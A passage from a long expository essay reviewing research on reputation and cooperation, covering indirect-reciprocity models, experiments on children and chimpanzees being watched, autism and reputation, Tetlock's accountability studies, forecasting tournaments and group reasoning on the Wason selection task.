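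The researchers tested each of the eight separately. Four of them, including simple standing and stern judging, accounted for less than 1 per cent of play in the long run, while unconditional defectors took over almost completely. *Consistent standing* was the most successful, at 89 per cent. Even so, its followers did not always help one another, because errors kept creating new disagreements. Average cooperation under this rule rarely exceeded 65 per cent across the conditions tested.

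Stern judging fails because a disagreement about one person spreads to others. Suppose Alice thinks Carl is good and Ben thinks he is bad. If Ruth helps Carl, Alice approves and Ben disapproves. If she refuses, their verdicts are reversed. Either way, they now disagree about Ruth too, and they will disagree about anyone they see dealing with her. In the simulations, stern judges' opinions of one another ended up no better than random.

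Simple standing has a different weakness. Refusing to help someone with a bad name is always acceptable, so defectors can earn a good name by refusing each other. In a population with equal numbers of standing players, defectors and unconditional helpers, the standing players regarded 31 per cent of the defectors as good. Consistent standing prevents this because it requires two people with bad names to help each other.

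People can limit the damage by holding more finely graded opinions. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) replaces the good-or-bad label with a score and finds that cooperation can then survive private judgements. With a long enough scale, a single misread act needn't turn a good reputation into a bad one. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that talking can also help. Rules that fail when everyone judges alone may sustain full cooperation when people discuss their opinions.

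Disagreement also changes what a player would have to think about. Ruth can look up Carl's label when reputations are public, but when they are private, refusing him is safe only if the onlookers think badly of him too, so she has to work out what they believe and perhaps what they have heard. Predicting what others find appropriate in this way takes much more inference than remembering labels. Hilbe's players don't attempt it and simply apply their rules and accept the result. They also can't explain a refusal, whereas a real Ruth could tell Alice that Carl has never helped anyone. If Alice could demand that explanation and think worse of Ruth for not having one, the game would include answerability as well as reputation.

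Language also raises *q*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, players who know only a fifth of their partners' reputations by observation fall short of the required third. If truthful gossip reveals a quarter of the rest, *q* rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, a defector's earnings fall to 1.8, and cooperation is stable again. But the gossip has to be honest, and people have to act on it. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) have language models play the game. They also prove that public reports from recipients can support cooperation if players care enough about the future, and show that universal defection remains stable if recipients lie or donors ignore the reports.

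### Students, neighbours and pictures of eyes

People do reward generosity towards others. In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) gave Swiss students repeated chances to donate money to other members of their group. A gift cost the donor one or two francs and brought the recipient four. Donors could see how generous a recipient had been in earlier rounds, and knew they would never meet the same person with the roles reversed. Students who had given more were more likely to receive. Despite the title, this isn't much evidence for image scoring over standing, because players who excuse justified refusals would also tend to favour generous recipients. According to Hilbe and colleagues, experiments suggest that some people never help, some always do, and others take account of context.

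Reputation is harder to use in a group. If six people pay into a common pool, nobody can withhold help from one free-rider without also withholding it from the other four. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, find that under the most robust rules for such games, a player in good standing contributes only if everyone else is in good standing too. Under some of these rules, once too many people lose their good standing, hardly anyone can regain it.

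Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002), in *Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'*, tested a less destructive arrangement with groups of six students. In some rounds, players chose whether to pay into a pool that the experimenters enlarged and divided equally among everyone, including those who had paid nothing. In other rounds they played the donation game, where they could refuse to give to a particular free-rider. Contributions to the pool stayed high while the two games alternated, but soon fell to zero once players no longer expected any donation rounds. The students were acting on a norm at a cost to themselves, which is one of the four abilities in social calibration, but apparently only while their reputation was useful to them.

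*Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity* (Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which 14 groups of nine students played a donation game and wrote comments about one another for other players to read. The comments were mostly accurate, in that cooperative players received kinder ones, and donors helped more after reading something positive. Gossip had a surprisingly strong effect, influencing donors even when they could see the record of what the person had done. This supports the idea that talking leads people to form similar opinions of one another. It also means that people can come to agree on something false, and that it is easier to ruin someone's reputation when donors trust comments over the record.

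The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment* (Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with an electricity company that wanted customers to join a scheme for preventing blackouts, which benefits everyone whether or not they join. The study involved 2,413 residents, who could sign up on sheets posted in shared areas of their housing. Some sheets asked for a name and flat number, which neighbours could see, and others asked only for a code that didn't identify the resident. Making names visible tripled participation, an effect more than four times that of the $25 the company had previously offered.

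The effect is large for such a small change to a form. But neighbours aren't strangers and will keep meeting for years, so the residents may have been thinking of direct reciprocity as much as indirect. The experiment shows that people respond to being identifiable and observed, but it doesn't isolate the mechanism in the donation game.

Some psychologists suspected that even a picture of an observer could make people more cooperative. Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006), in *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, put a picture above the honesty box in a university coffee room, alternating each week between eyes and flowers. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes. The finding became famous, but it has not held up well as a general effect on generosity. Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial surveillance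 cues do not increase generosity*, ran two meta-analyses of the available experiments and found no reliable effect on either how much people gave or whether they gave anything.

This failure does little to weaken the case for reputation, because a poster can't remember who paid for coffee or tell the rest of the department. The residents' neighbours could remember what the residents did and tell others. The failure does count against the stronger claim that we evolved a reflex to be generous at any hint of a face.

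### Choosing partners

The donation game pairs players at random, and the donor can only help or refuse. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, think this leaves out what mattered most in human evolution. On their account, people compete to be chosen for joint ventures that benefit both sides, and anyone who takes too large a share loses potential partners.

Suppose a man and a woman can catch ten fish together, and he proposes to keep seven. If she could easily find an equally good partner who would split the catch evenly, she leaves. If he offers her seven instead, she stays, but he gives away more than he needed to. When both have equally good alternatives, the offers settle around five each. Partner choice therefore explains how much a fair person gives, which the donation game can't represent when the only options are helping and refusing.

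Choosing partners also avoids the problem that undermined image scoring. Ruth needed a special rule to excuse her for refusing Carl, because onlookers could mistake her refusal for meanness. Someone who leaves a greedy partner for a fair one benefits immediately, so she has a reason to leave whatever onlookers think. As long as a better partner is available, she can punish greed without losing anything herself.

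That last condition is the weak point of the theory. A person with poor alternatives should settle for three fish, and one with excellent alternatives could demand eight. A market for partners can explain our sense that equal contributions deserve equal shares only if our ancestors' alternatives were roughly equal for a long time, which is difficult to check.

The experiments with adults don't show which of the two accounts is right. The Swiss students rewarded generosity even though they couldn't choose their partners, which looks like indirect reciprocity. But people who evolved to choose partners by their record might well respond to that record even when an experimenter assigns the partners. Both theories require that people can be identified and that others remember what they did. Under indirect reciprocity, people then withhold help from those with a bad record, while under partner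 choice they cooperate with someone else instead.

Partner choice may also help to explain why people are often fair when nobody seems to be looking. If someone gains 2 by cheating but would lose a partnership worth 40 if discovered, cheating leaves him worse off on average whenever the chance of discovery exceeds 5 per cent. Few people can estimate such chances reliably, so a habit of fairness could work better than calculating each time. People with that habit would also have little reason to act differently when shown a picture of eyes.

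### Cooperation with hardly any intelligence

Nowak and Sigmund wrote that the politicking needed to assess others and protect one's own status "has probably been a major force for shaping our intelligence". Their model doesn't test this, because players differ only in a whole number, *k*, which can change from one generation to the next. They can't evolve better memory or an ability to deceive. If anything, the simulations show that reputation can sustain cooperation with little intelligence when everyone can see the scores.

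To support the claim about intelligence, a model would have to let players use resources for extra thinking and benefit from it, perhaps by detecting lies or anticipating how others will judge an ambiguous refusal. The donation game doesn't model brains. González-Forero and Gardner's simulation of the growing brain includes the resources that thinking uses, but it leaves out reputation. Until someone combines the two, the argument from reputation to large brains rests on plausibility.

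As *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) points out, the standard models also impose one assessment rule on everybody from outside, despite experimental evidence that people's rules differ. Real people have to find out what their neighbours disapprove of, and they sometimes argue about whether the neighbours are right. Even learning that a good reputation is beneficial can be hard, because the reward for an act comes only through other players' opinions. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) had to design a learning algorithm for this problem.

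Even a model with all of this added would mainly reward understanding other people. An animal could become very good at tracking reputations and remain hopeless with objects, as Jolly thought her lemurs were. Anyone who derives general intelligence from reputation has to explain why the skill spread to problems where other people's opinions don't matter.

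## Five-year-olds who know they are being watched

Unlike players in the donation game, whose rules are fixed from the start, children have to find out what others approve of, and at some age they also begin to care about it. They may care what others think of them well before they can talk about it. Psychologists used to put the age at about eight, because younger children could not explain in interviews why anyone would want to make a good impression. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, instead gave children chances to steal and to help, and counted what they did.

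The 96 children in the study were, on average, just under five. Each child had a sheet with places for five stickers. In the stealing task, the child received only four, and the missing sticker was on a second sheet nearby, which the experimenter had said was for another child who would play later. In the helping task, the child received a spare sticker and could take it home or leave it for the next child, whose sheet lacked one. The experimenter then left the room. For half of the children, a slightly older child from another group at the same day-care centre sat a metre and a half away and watched, listening to an audiobook so that the two wouldn't talk.

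Each of the four groups had 24 children, and each child had three turns. Children who were alone stole on 24 per cent of their turns (roughly 17 thefts), and children who were watched stole on 4 per cent (roughly 3). Children who were alone helped on 11 per cent of their turns, and those who were watched helped on 28 per cent. Only the difference in stealing was statistically significant (p = .02, against p = .07 for helping), and both tests were one-tailed, so they could detect a difference only in the predicted direction.

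In Engelmann and colleagues' study, the estimated effects of being watched on stealing and helping were about equally large, and both were uncertain because there were so few children. If you pick one watched and one unwatched child at random and count ties as half, the unwatched child stole more about 61 per cent of the time, and the watched child helped more about 60 per cent of the time. With no effect, both figures would be 50. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that small children grasp a ban on stealing more easily than a duty to help, which may be true, but there is hardly a difference here for it to explain. The uncertainty is often missing from later accounts. Katz, Kushnir and Tomasello (2023), for example, describe the children as both less likely to steal and more likely to share.

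The researchers think fear of punishment is an unlikely explanation because the watcher was another child. But a six-year-old can still tell a teacher about a theft. The helping task is better evidence against this explanation, since nobody punishes a child for keeping a sticker that an adult said she could keep.

### What the other child has to know

*Young Children Are More Generous When Others Are Aware of Their Actions* (Leimgruber, Shaw and colleagues, 2012), published the same day, examined how much the recipient has to see for children to be more generous. In the study, 32 five-year-olds decided whether a classmate got one sticker or four. The giver's own share was the same either way. For half of the givers, a board hid them and the stickers from the recipient. Every giver made some choices with clear containers and some with opaque ones, whose contents the recipient couldn't see.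 The table shows how often givers chose four stickers.

| | Clear containers | Opaque containers |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient in view | 67% | 30% |
| Recipient behind a board | 30% | 14% |

A child choosing at random would have been generous half the time. These children mostly chose the stingy option, even though it gained them nothing, unless a classmate could see what she was missing. Averaged over both types of container, the board reduced generous choices from 48 to 22 per cent, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. That is very large for psychology, and it may well be an overestimate because there were only 16 children on each side of the comparison.

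Some of this seems to have causes other than concern for reputation. Clear containers still doubled the rate of generous choices when the recipient was behind the board and couldn't see what was chosen. Givers may also have wanted to avoid seeing a classmate disappointed. Leimgruber and colleagues reply that children were stingy with opaque containers even when they could see the recipient's face. But a recipient who doesn't know that she could have had four stickers has less reason to look disappointed. They also accept that calling the task a game, with stickers as points towards a prize, may have made the children competitive, in which case the audience restrained their rivalry rather than making them kind.

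In Leimgruber's experiment, the watcher was a classmate who gained or lost by the child's choice and could later take revenge or return the favour. Engelmann's watcher had no stake in the stickers, so that experiment comes closer to testing indirect reciprocity. It is also the only one of the two in which the child had to give something up to behave well.

### What later experiments found

Later researchers mostly changed the task rather than repeating it exactly. In *Young Children's Reputational Strategies in a Peer Group Context*, Rapp, Engelmann and colleagues (2019) had no one watch the children, who knew only that they might be found out later. Children in groups of four each received ten stickers and, sitting in separate compartments and wearing earmuffs, could give some to another kindergarten. Beforehand, the experimenter told them that a screen would later show the group a picture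 of the child who had given most, the child who had given least, or a child picked at random.

Four-year-olds gave an average of 4.7 stickers when the screen was going to show the most generous child, 3.9 when it was going to show the least generous, and 2.4 when the picture would be random. So they were already trying to earn a good opinion that others would form only later. Among five-year-olds, the chance of being shown as the most generous had more effect than the risk of being shown as the least generous. This is a good strategy, because an average gift is enough to avoid coming last but not to come first. But the difference between the two ages narrowly missed statistical significance, so four-year-olds may be capable of the same strategy.

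A stricter test gave a weaker result. *If she watches, I will share* (Christner, Sticker and colleagues, 2025) reported a preregistered experiment with 156 children aged five to eight, who could each give away up to six balloons. Some believed that another child was watching by video, some had a watcher in the room who could give them something later, some saw themselves on a tablet's camera, and some were unobserved. The planned comparisons found no significant effect (p = .060 and .107). A difference appeared only in unplanned analyses. In one-tailed tests, each of the two watched groups gave more than the unobserved group (p = .032 and .036). With the watched groups pooled, watched children gave an average of 2.46 balloons and unobserved children 1.98 (p = .019), a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

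Children who could see themselves on the tablet gave 1.97 balloons, almost exactly as many as unobserved children, so self-consciousness alone apparently doesn't produce the effect of being watched. Whether the watcher could give something back also made no difference, although *Young children care more about their reputation with ingroup members* (2013) had found that five-year-olds shared more when the child watching could reciprocate later.

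Adults can be the audience too. Fujii, Takagishi and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Direct and Indirect Monitoring on Generosity Among Preschoolers*, found that five-year-olds gave more when an experimenter watched them than when a screen showed flowers. A picture of staring eyes had no such effect, which matches most of the research on adults. But the review *Audience effects* describes a sharing game with children aged 6 to 12 in which being watched by peers influenced only those over nine. Ignoring such results would make my reading of these studies too generous.

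 An audience probably does make many five-year-olds behave better, but by less, and less reliably, than the 2012 papers suggest.

Children can also seek a good reputation without behaving well if others can't check. In *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds*, children shared selfishly when unobserved, then exaggerated to a peer how many stickers they had given. They evidently knew they should share more, but they weren't willing to give up the stickers. *Being honest won't pay* reports that seven-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, begin to predict that other people will lie for the sake of their reputations. Children may therefore manage their own reputations before they can recognise when others are doing the same.

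### Chimpanzees with an audience

Engelmann and colleagues also tested 14 chimpanzees, with a high-ranking male watching and a low-ranking female gaining or losing food. Being watched made no detectable difference to how often the chimpanzees helped or stole. They helped on 34 per cent of turns when watched and 36 per cent when not, and stole on 20 and 23 per cent respectively.

However, a chimpanzee that stole got nothing, because pulling the rope moved the female's food to where no one could reach it. The researchers designed it this way because they expected chimpanzees to take food from a subordinate almost every time if they could eat it. This makes the comparison uneven, because the children had a temptation for the audience to restrain, while the chimpanzees had no motive to pull the rope except spite.

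Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello, in *The effects of being watched on resource acquisition*, later put both species in the same three situations. Chimpanzees and children both worked to get more resources when a rival was doing the same task, but only the children did so when someone just watched. This makes the species difference more convincing, although the same three researchers ran both studies. A spectator can also distract or excite a chimpanzee that has no idea it has a reputation. *Audience presence influences cognitive task performance in chimpanzees* found effects on touch-screen tasks, whereas *Chimpanzees' working memory is not affected by the presence and activity* found none from zoo visitors.

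### Protest, promises and reasons

Children hold others to rules before they show much sign of managing their own reputations. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game. A puppet then asked to join in and made a mistake. In a control condition, the puppet did the same thing in a context where it was not a mistake. Both ages objected to the mistakes, and three-year-olds in particular said things like "No! It does not go like this!" They were telling the puppet how anyone should play, not just asking it to stop, which Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) call an agent-neutral grasp of the rule.

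Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, question how much studies of such protests can reveal about early understanding of norms. A child might object because the puppet has spoiled a game she was enjoying, without thinking that it has done anything wrong. The control condition makes it unlikely that she simply dislikes the movement, but it doesn't show that she understands obligations outside games, such as sharing food, where breaking the rule wrongs another person and isn't just a failure to play properly.

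In *Young children's understanding of joint commitments* (Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues, 2009), an adult abruptly stopped playing with a child. Three-year-olds tried to re-engage her, or waited for her to start again, more often if the two had agreed to play together than if she had just joined in. Two-year-olds did not make this distinction. When an experimenter enticed three- and four-year-olds away from a game, they were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for example with a look or by handing over the toy, if they had agreed to play. *Young children mostly keep, and expect others to keep, their promises* (Kanngiesser, Köymen and Tomasello, 2017) found that three- and five-year-olds protested when a partner broke an explicit promise to share stickers.

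Preschoolers also start to justify themselves to one another. In *Reasoning during joint decision-making by preschool peers*, Köymen, Rosenbaum and Tomasello (2014) asked pairs of children to agree on where to put things in a toy zoo, and even three-year-olds gave some reasons for their proposals. Answerability here goes beyond reputation, because a child who wants her partner to accept a proposal needs a reason that counts for him too, not just his good opinion of her.

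Protest and commitments appear at around age three, simple reasons soon after, and clear reputation management at around four or five, though this order is rough and could change with better tasks. *Early Reputation Management* reports that three-year-olds were more generous after seeing pictures of eyes, although most attempts to influence people with such pictures have failed.

### Tomasello's account and a simpler one

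Michael Tomasello, who worked on many of these experiments, uses them in *Becoming Human* (2019) to explain how children come to think objectively and normatively. His account begins at around nine months, when an infant and an adult start to look at the same toy together, each knowing that the other is looking too. This gives the infant a basis for separating the toy from any one person's view of it.

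Working with a partner introduces standards for each role. If two children carry a box together, either can complain when the other lets go. The standard applies to whoever has that role, so it isn't just one child's preference. At about three, children begin to think of themselves as members of a group and treat its ways of doing things as binding on everyone. *Young children enforce social norms* attributes their protests against rule-breaking to this growing identification with their cultural group. Children can now treat a claim as true, or an action as wrong, from anyone's point of view, not only their own or their partner's.

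Peers then matter because neither child can simply give the other orders. A child has to offer reasons that an equal would accept, and with practice she can raise the objections herself before anyone else does. On this account, when she reasons by herself, she is partly arguing with an imagined partner. She regulates her conduct in a similar way, by criticizing herself as her partner would have.

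Tomasello gives answerability a much larger role than reputation. In a passage that Christner and colleagues quote, he writes that children's strategic impression management "is clearly not moral". A child who shares only while someone is looking has learned what happens to people who don't share, but she hasn't yet accepted that she owes anyone a share.

A competing explanation is that children learn norms mainly by watching what people do and inferring the rule. Grueneisen (2019) cites studies in which preschoolers readily picked up arbitrary rules by observing adults, or from very small cues in what they saw and heard. Tomasello himself co-authored one of those studies. If a child can infer a rule from an adult's behaviour, she can learn it without being punished for breaking it, and perhaps without a partner to argue with.

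This is strong evidence about how children learn *particular* norms, since they learn far too many for someone to have corrected them on each one. It is weaker evidence about where they got the idea that there are right and wrong ways to do things. By the age of three, a child has heard "no" and "not like that" many times, and she may need that experience before she can see an adult's action as an example of a rule. Or she may already be prepared to see actions that way and learn only the details from corrections. Experiments on three-year-olds come too late to separate these possibilities.

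The order of development doesn't prove Tomasello right either. Children learn to walk before they learn to make promises, but walking doesn't teach them what a promise is. To show that commitments and arguments with peers produce objective thought, researchers would have to vary how much of both children experience and then measure whether their thinking becomes more objective.

### When the feedback does not get through

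Researchers can't deprive children of social consequences on purpose, but injury, neglect and developmental differences sometimes change either the feedback or its effects.

*Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two young adults who had had damage to the front of the brain since infancy. A vehicle had run over one at 15 months, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other at three months. Both had normal basic intellectual abilities and grew up in stable, middle-class homes with siblings who behaved normally. Yet both lied and stole, had few lasting friendships and showed little remorse. Punishment and other attempts to change their behaviour had little effect.

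They also reasoned badly about moral problems. Given the kind of dilemmas psychologists use to measure moral development, they argued like much younger children, largely in terms of avoiding punishment. People who suffer similar damage as adults may behave just as badly but can usually still say what one ought to do. A natural interpretation is that the adults had learned about right and wrong before their injuries, while the two injured as infants never could, because punishment and praise didn't affect them normally. In terms of the four links, other people observed them and treated them differently, but their behaviour didn't change.

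This is also some evidence against the idea that observation is enough. Both patients could learn language and facts, and both grew up among people who followed ordinary norms. But the damaged region may be necessary for moral reasoning itself, however a person acquires it. The patients also did poorly on a gambling task with financial penalties, so they may have had trouble with consequences in general. And two patients are too few to separate the effects of the injury from those of everything else in their lives.

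The nearest thing to an experiment on deprivation is the Bucharest Early Intervention Project in Romania. Researchers randomly assigned 136 children living in institutions, aged between about six months and two and a half years, half to foster families and half to usual care. Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues (2007) reported in *Cognitive recovery in socially deprived young children* that at four and a half the foster children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for those assigned to usual care. Local children who had never lived in an institution averaged 109. Children who moved to foster families earlier generally gained more.

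Random assignment means that the foster children weren't just the healthier or more appealing ones, so living with a family seems to have raised their intelligence. But foster children got more conversation, play and affection, and saw the same few adults every day instead of staff on changing shifts. Any of these could have helped. Institutions had sanctions too, since overworked staff can scold a child they hardly know, but they lacked adults who knew the children and would still be there next month. The trial therefore supports social embedding much better than answerability, and it can't show whether reputation contributed anything.

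### Autistic adults and misunderstanding in both directions

If human intelligence depended on caring about one's reputation, people who ignored an audience should have trouble well beyond social life. In *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*, Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2011) asked autistic adults of normal intelligence and a matched comparison group to make real donations to charity, sometimes alone and sometimes with an observer present. The comparison group gave more when observed, but the autistic adults did not. Both groups did better on a test of sustained attention when someone was watching, so the autistic participants had noticed the observer. The researchers concluded that autistic people cannot take into account what others think of them.

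The donations don't fully support that conclusion. Each group had only about ten people. Someone may also understand that a donation would impress the observer but decide that this is a bad reason to give. Many moral codes recommend giving the same amount in public and in private.

*Reputation management* (Cage, Pellicano and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the ability was missing. Its autistic participants also gave no more to charity when observed. But they did give more when the observer was the person receiving the money and would later have a chance to give some back, though the increase was smaller than in the comparison group. They could evidently take an observer's opinion into account when they had a reason to. The researchers suggest that autistic people may expect less reciprocity from others, which would be a reasonable expectation for someone who has been treated badly however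 they behaved.

The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, objects more broadly to studies that look for the fault only in autistic people. In *On the ontological status of autism* (2012), he describes a *double empathy problem*. When two people experience the world very differently, each has trouble understanding the other, but the one in the majority can treat their own way of communicating as normal and call the other person impaired. If he is right, autistic people should understand one another better than either group understands the other, and non-autistic people should often misjudge autistic people.

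The evidence for the first prediction is mixed. In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, 2020), people passed a story along chains of eight. Chains of autistic people preserved as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. A larger 2025 study by many of the same researchers did not find this extra loss, which weakens the claim that the mismatch itself causes the trouble. It still found no general deficit in autistic people's ability to pass on information, which counts against the older view.

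The evidence that non-autistic people misjudge autistic people is stronger. In *Neurotypical peers are less willing to interact with those with autism based on thin slice judgments*, Sasson, Faso and colleagues (2017) showed observers brief samples of autistic and non-autistic people's social behaviour. The observers formed worse impressions of the autistic people and were less willing to spend time with them. The difference disappeared when observers read only a transcript of what each person had said.

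People may treat an autistic child worse because they dislike her voice or the way she moves, even if she has broken no norm she could identify. Following every rule perfectly might not improve how they treat her. If she then pays less attention to her reputation, that doesn't show that she is unable to learn from social consequences, since she may have little to learn from the ones she meets.

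## Adults who must justify their judgements

Experimenters can add or remove social consequences for adults too. Since the early 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues have told some participants, but not others, that they will have to explain their judgements to somebody. Psychologists call this expectation *accountability*. It covers the part of answerability that involves giving reasons, and participants usually risk little more than a stranger's good opinion.

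In an experiment by Tetlock and Kim (1987), people predicted how others had answered a personality test and said how confident they were. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) report in *Accountability* that those who expected to justify themselves made more accurate predictions and were less overconfident. They also thought about the evidence in more complex ways, which seemed to explain both improvements. In a legal task, people who expected to justify themselves remembered more of the evidence and did not give extra weight to whatever came first.

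### Who is asking

Later experiments varied what people knew about their audience. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 participants for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some answered anonymously. Others expected a taped conversation with another participant, who was either a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they did not know. Half wrote down their thoughts before taking a position on the issues, and the other half afterwards.

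Coders scored the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7. A participant who simply called capital punishment barbaric got a 1. One who was torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person got a 3. The table shows the average scores.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
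| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People thought in more complex ways when they didn't know what the audience believed and had not yet taken a position. They seem to have been trying to anticipate objections from any viewpoint. Once they had taken a position, expecting a conversation made their thinking simpler than that of the anonymous participants, because they concentrated on reasons why they were right.

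Participants who knew their audience's views, and wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, shifted towards those views. On a 7-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, anonymous participants averaged 4.80, those expecting to talk to a liberal 5.48, and those expecting to talk to a conservative 4.36. People who had to state their position straight away didn't shift significantly, even though they also knew whom they would be talking to. Tetlock and his co-authors had thought of this kind of conformity as a quick way to avoid effort, but it apparently required time to imagine how the other person saw the issue. Some participants may therefore have been partly persuaded by the arguments they imagined, as well as wanting to please their partner.

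The improvement in thinking was modest. Even the best group averaged 2.05, well short of the score for recognising two sides of an issue. The scale measures how people express their thoughts, not whether they are right. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that presidents score higher when they use qualifiers such as "however" and "but", which a speaker can easily add without thinking any harder.

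Tetlock and Boettger's experiment shows how careful thinking can make a judgement worse. If you had to predict the grades of Robert, a student who studies only three hours a week, you would probably guess that they are low. Suppose you then learn that he is cheerful, plays tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and has never dated one person for longer than two months. These facts are irrelevant to his grades, but they move people's predictions back towards the average, a shift psychologists call the *dilution effect*.

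Accountable participants diluted their predictions more than unaccountable ones. They also responded more strongly to additional relevant facts, so they hadn't just become afraid of extreme answers. They used more of the information without getting better at judging which parts mattered. Some may have assumed that the experimenter had a reason for mentioning Robert's tennis, although the instructions warned them that the information might not be useful.

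Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias and when it increases it. They concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking only when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also be well informed, care about both accuracy and how people reach their judgements, and have a legitimate reason to ask about those judgements.

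Many workplaces don't meet these conditions. Employees often know what their manager thinks and have already defended a position. Hall (2015) lists studies that linked accountability to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information.

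A chapter on intelligence analysts published by the National Academies distinguishes how having to justify judgements affects what analysts say they think from how it affects the way they think. People who shift their views towards those of a known audience may be very good at predicting what others find appropriate, but their stated confidence may be only weakly related to whether they are right.

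### Answering for the method or the result

Organisations can hold people accountable for how they reach a judgement (*process accountability*) or for whether it turns out to be right (*outcome accountability*). A doctor might have to show that she ordered the recommended tests, or she might have to answer for how many of her patients recovered.

In laboratory studies, process accountability has usually done better than outcome accountability, and in one experiment it produced better-calibrated probability judgements. A common explanation is that people who answer for results become anxious and rigid, whereas those who answer for their methods know that bad luck won't count against them.

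However, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock argue in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2014) that many of these comparisons were uneven. Experimenters usually didn't tell the process group what they considered a good method, so participants had to prepare for all sorts of criticism. Employees often know the approved method and can follow it even when it is bad. The process group also tended to get an interview with someone interested in their reasoning, while the outcome group sometimes got only a cash bonus for good results. People in the outcome group may have felt less respected, which could also have affected their performance.

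*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two systems over ten months, with 1,850 forecasters and 137 questions about world events. One question was whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. The forecasters gave probabilities and could revise them until each question closed.

The study measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't). If you say that an event is 75 per cent likely and it happens, you score (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.5. Exaggerating your confidence makes your expected score worse. If you believe an event is 70 per cent likely, you can expect a score of 0.42 if you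 say so, and 0.50 if you say 90 per cent to sound more impressive.

Chang and colleagues scored the outcome group only on accuracy. In the process group, half the score depended on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often and citing sources. The other half came from other forecasters, who rated how useful the written explanations were and how well they applied the training everyone had received. A hybrid group's score gave equal weight to accuracy and process.

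When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. On questions with two options, always giving 63 per cent to the right answer would score about 0.28, and always giving it 59 per cent would score about 0.33. The difference between the groups was smaller when forecasters were scored individually, and only just statistically significant, but it was larger on questions that came later in the season.

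Everyone learned how the events turned out, but the outcome group also received accuracy scores about three times a month, while the process group got a detailed breakdown of its accuracy only after the season ended. More frequent scoring may therefore have helped as much as having to answer for the scores. The Brier score measures both how well forecasters tell likely events from unlikely ones and how well their confidence matches their accuracy, so the results don't show how much of the improvement was in calibration.

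The difference looks much larger when people who weren't accountable at all, who scored 0.411, are compared with an outcome-accountable group, which scored 0.282. But this is weaker evidence, because the groups were not well matched and the unaccountable forecasters received no feedback. I would put much more weight on the comparison between process and outcome accountability.

The process group did write more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6 per cent of the time after reading one, against 8.2 per cent for the outcome group's. The changes were about equally helpful whichever group had written the explanation, so readers weren't just being swayed by better rhetoric. But they had to rate the explanations before anyone knew what would happen, and people who rate a chatbot's answers often can't check them either. In both cases, raters who want the truth may still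 reward something else.

### Why groups solve a puzzle that individuals fail

People in Tetlock's experiments prepared for objections they had to imagine, but people in a group can hear real ones. The best-known demonstration of this uses a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and you can see E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other"?

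- **E:** An odd number on the back would break the rule, so you have to turn it over.
- **K:** The rule says nothing about consonants, so you can leave it.
- **4:** A vowel would fit the rule and a consonant wouldn't break it, so you can leave this one too.
- **7:** A vowel on the back would break the rule, so you have to turn it over.

The answer is E and 7, but most people choose E and 4, or only E. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 9 per cent of students working alone (3 of 32) got it right, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six (15 of 20).

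Perhaps each successful group contained one student who knew the answer. If 9 per cent of students can solve the puzzle alone, about 40 per cent of groups should include a solver, well below the 75 per cent that succeeded. But the 9 per cent is a rough estimate, based on 3 students out of 32. If the true rate were 20 per cent, about 70 per cent of groups would include a solver. The experiment is therefore better evidence that groups recognise a correct argument than that they discover one nobody had thought of.

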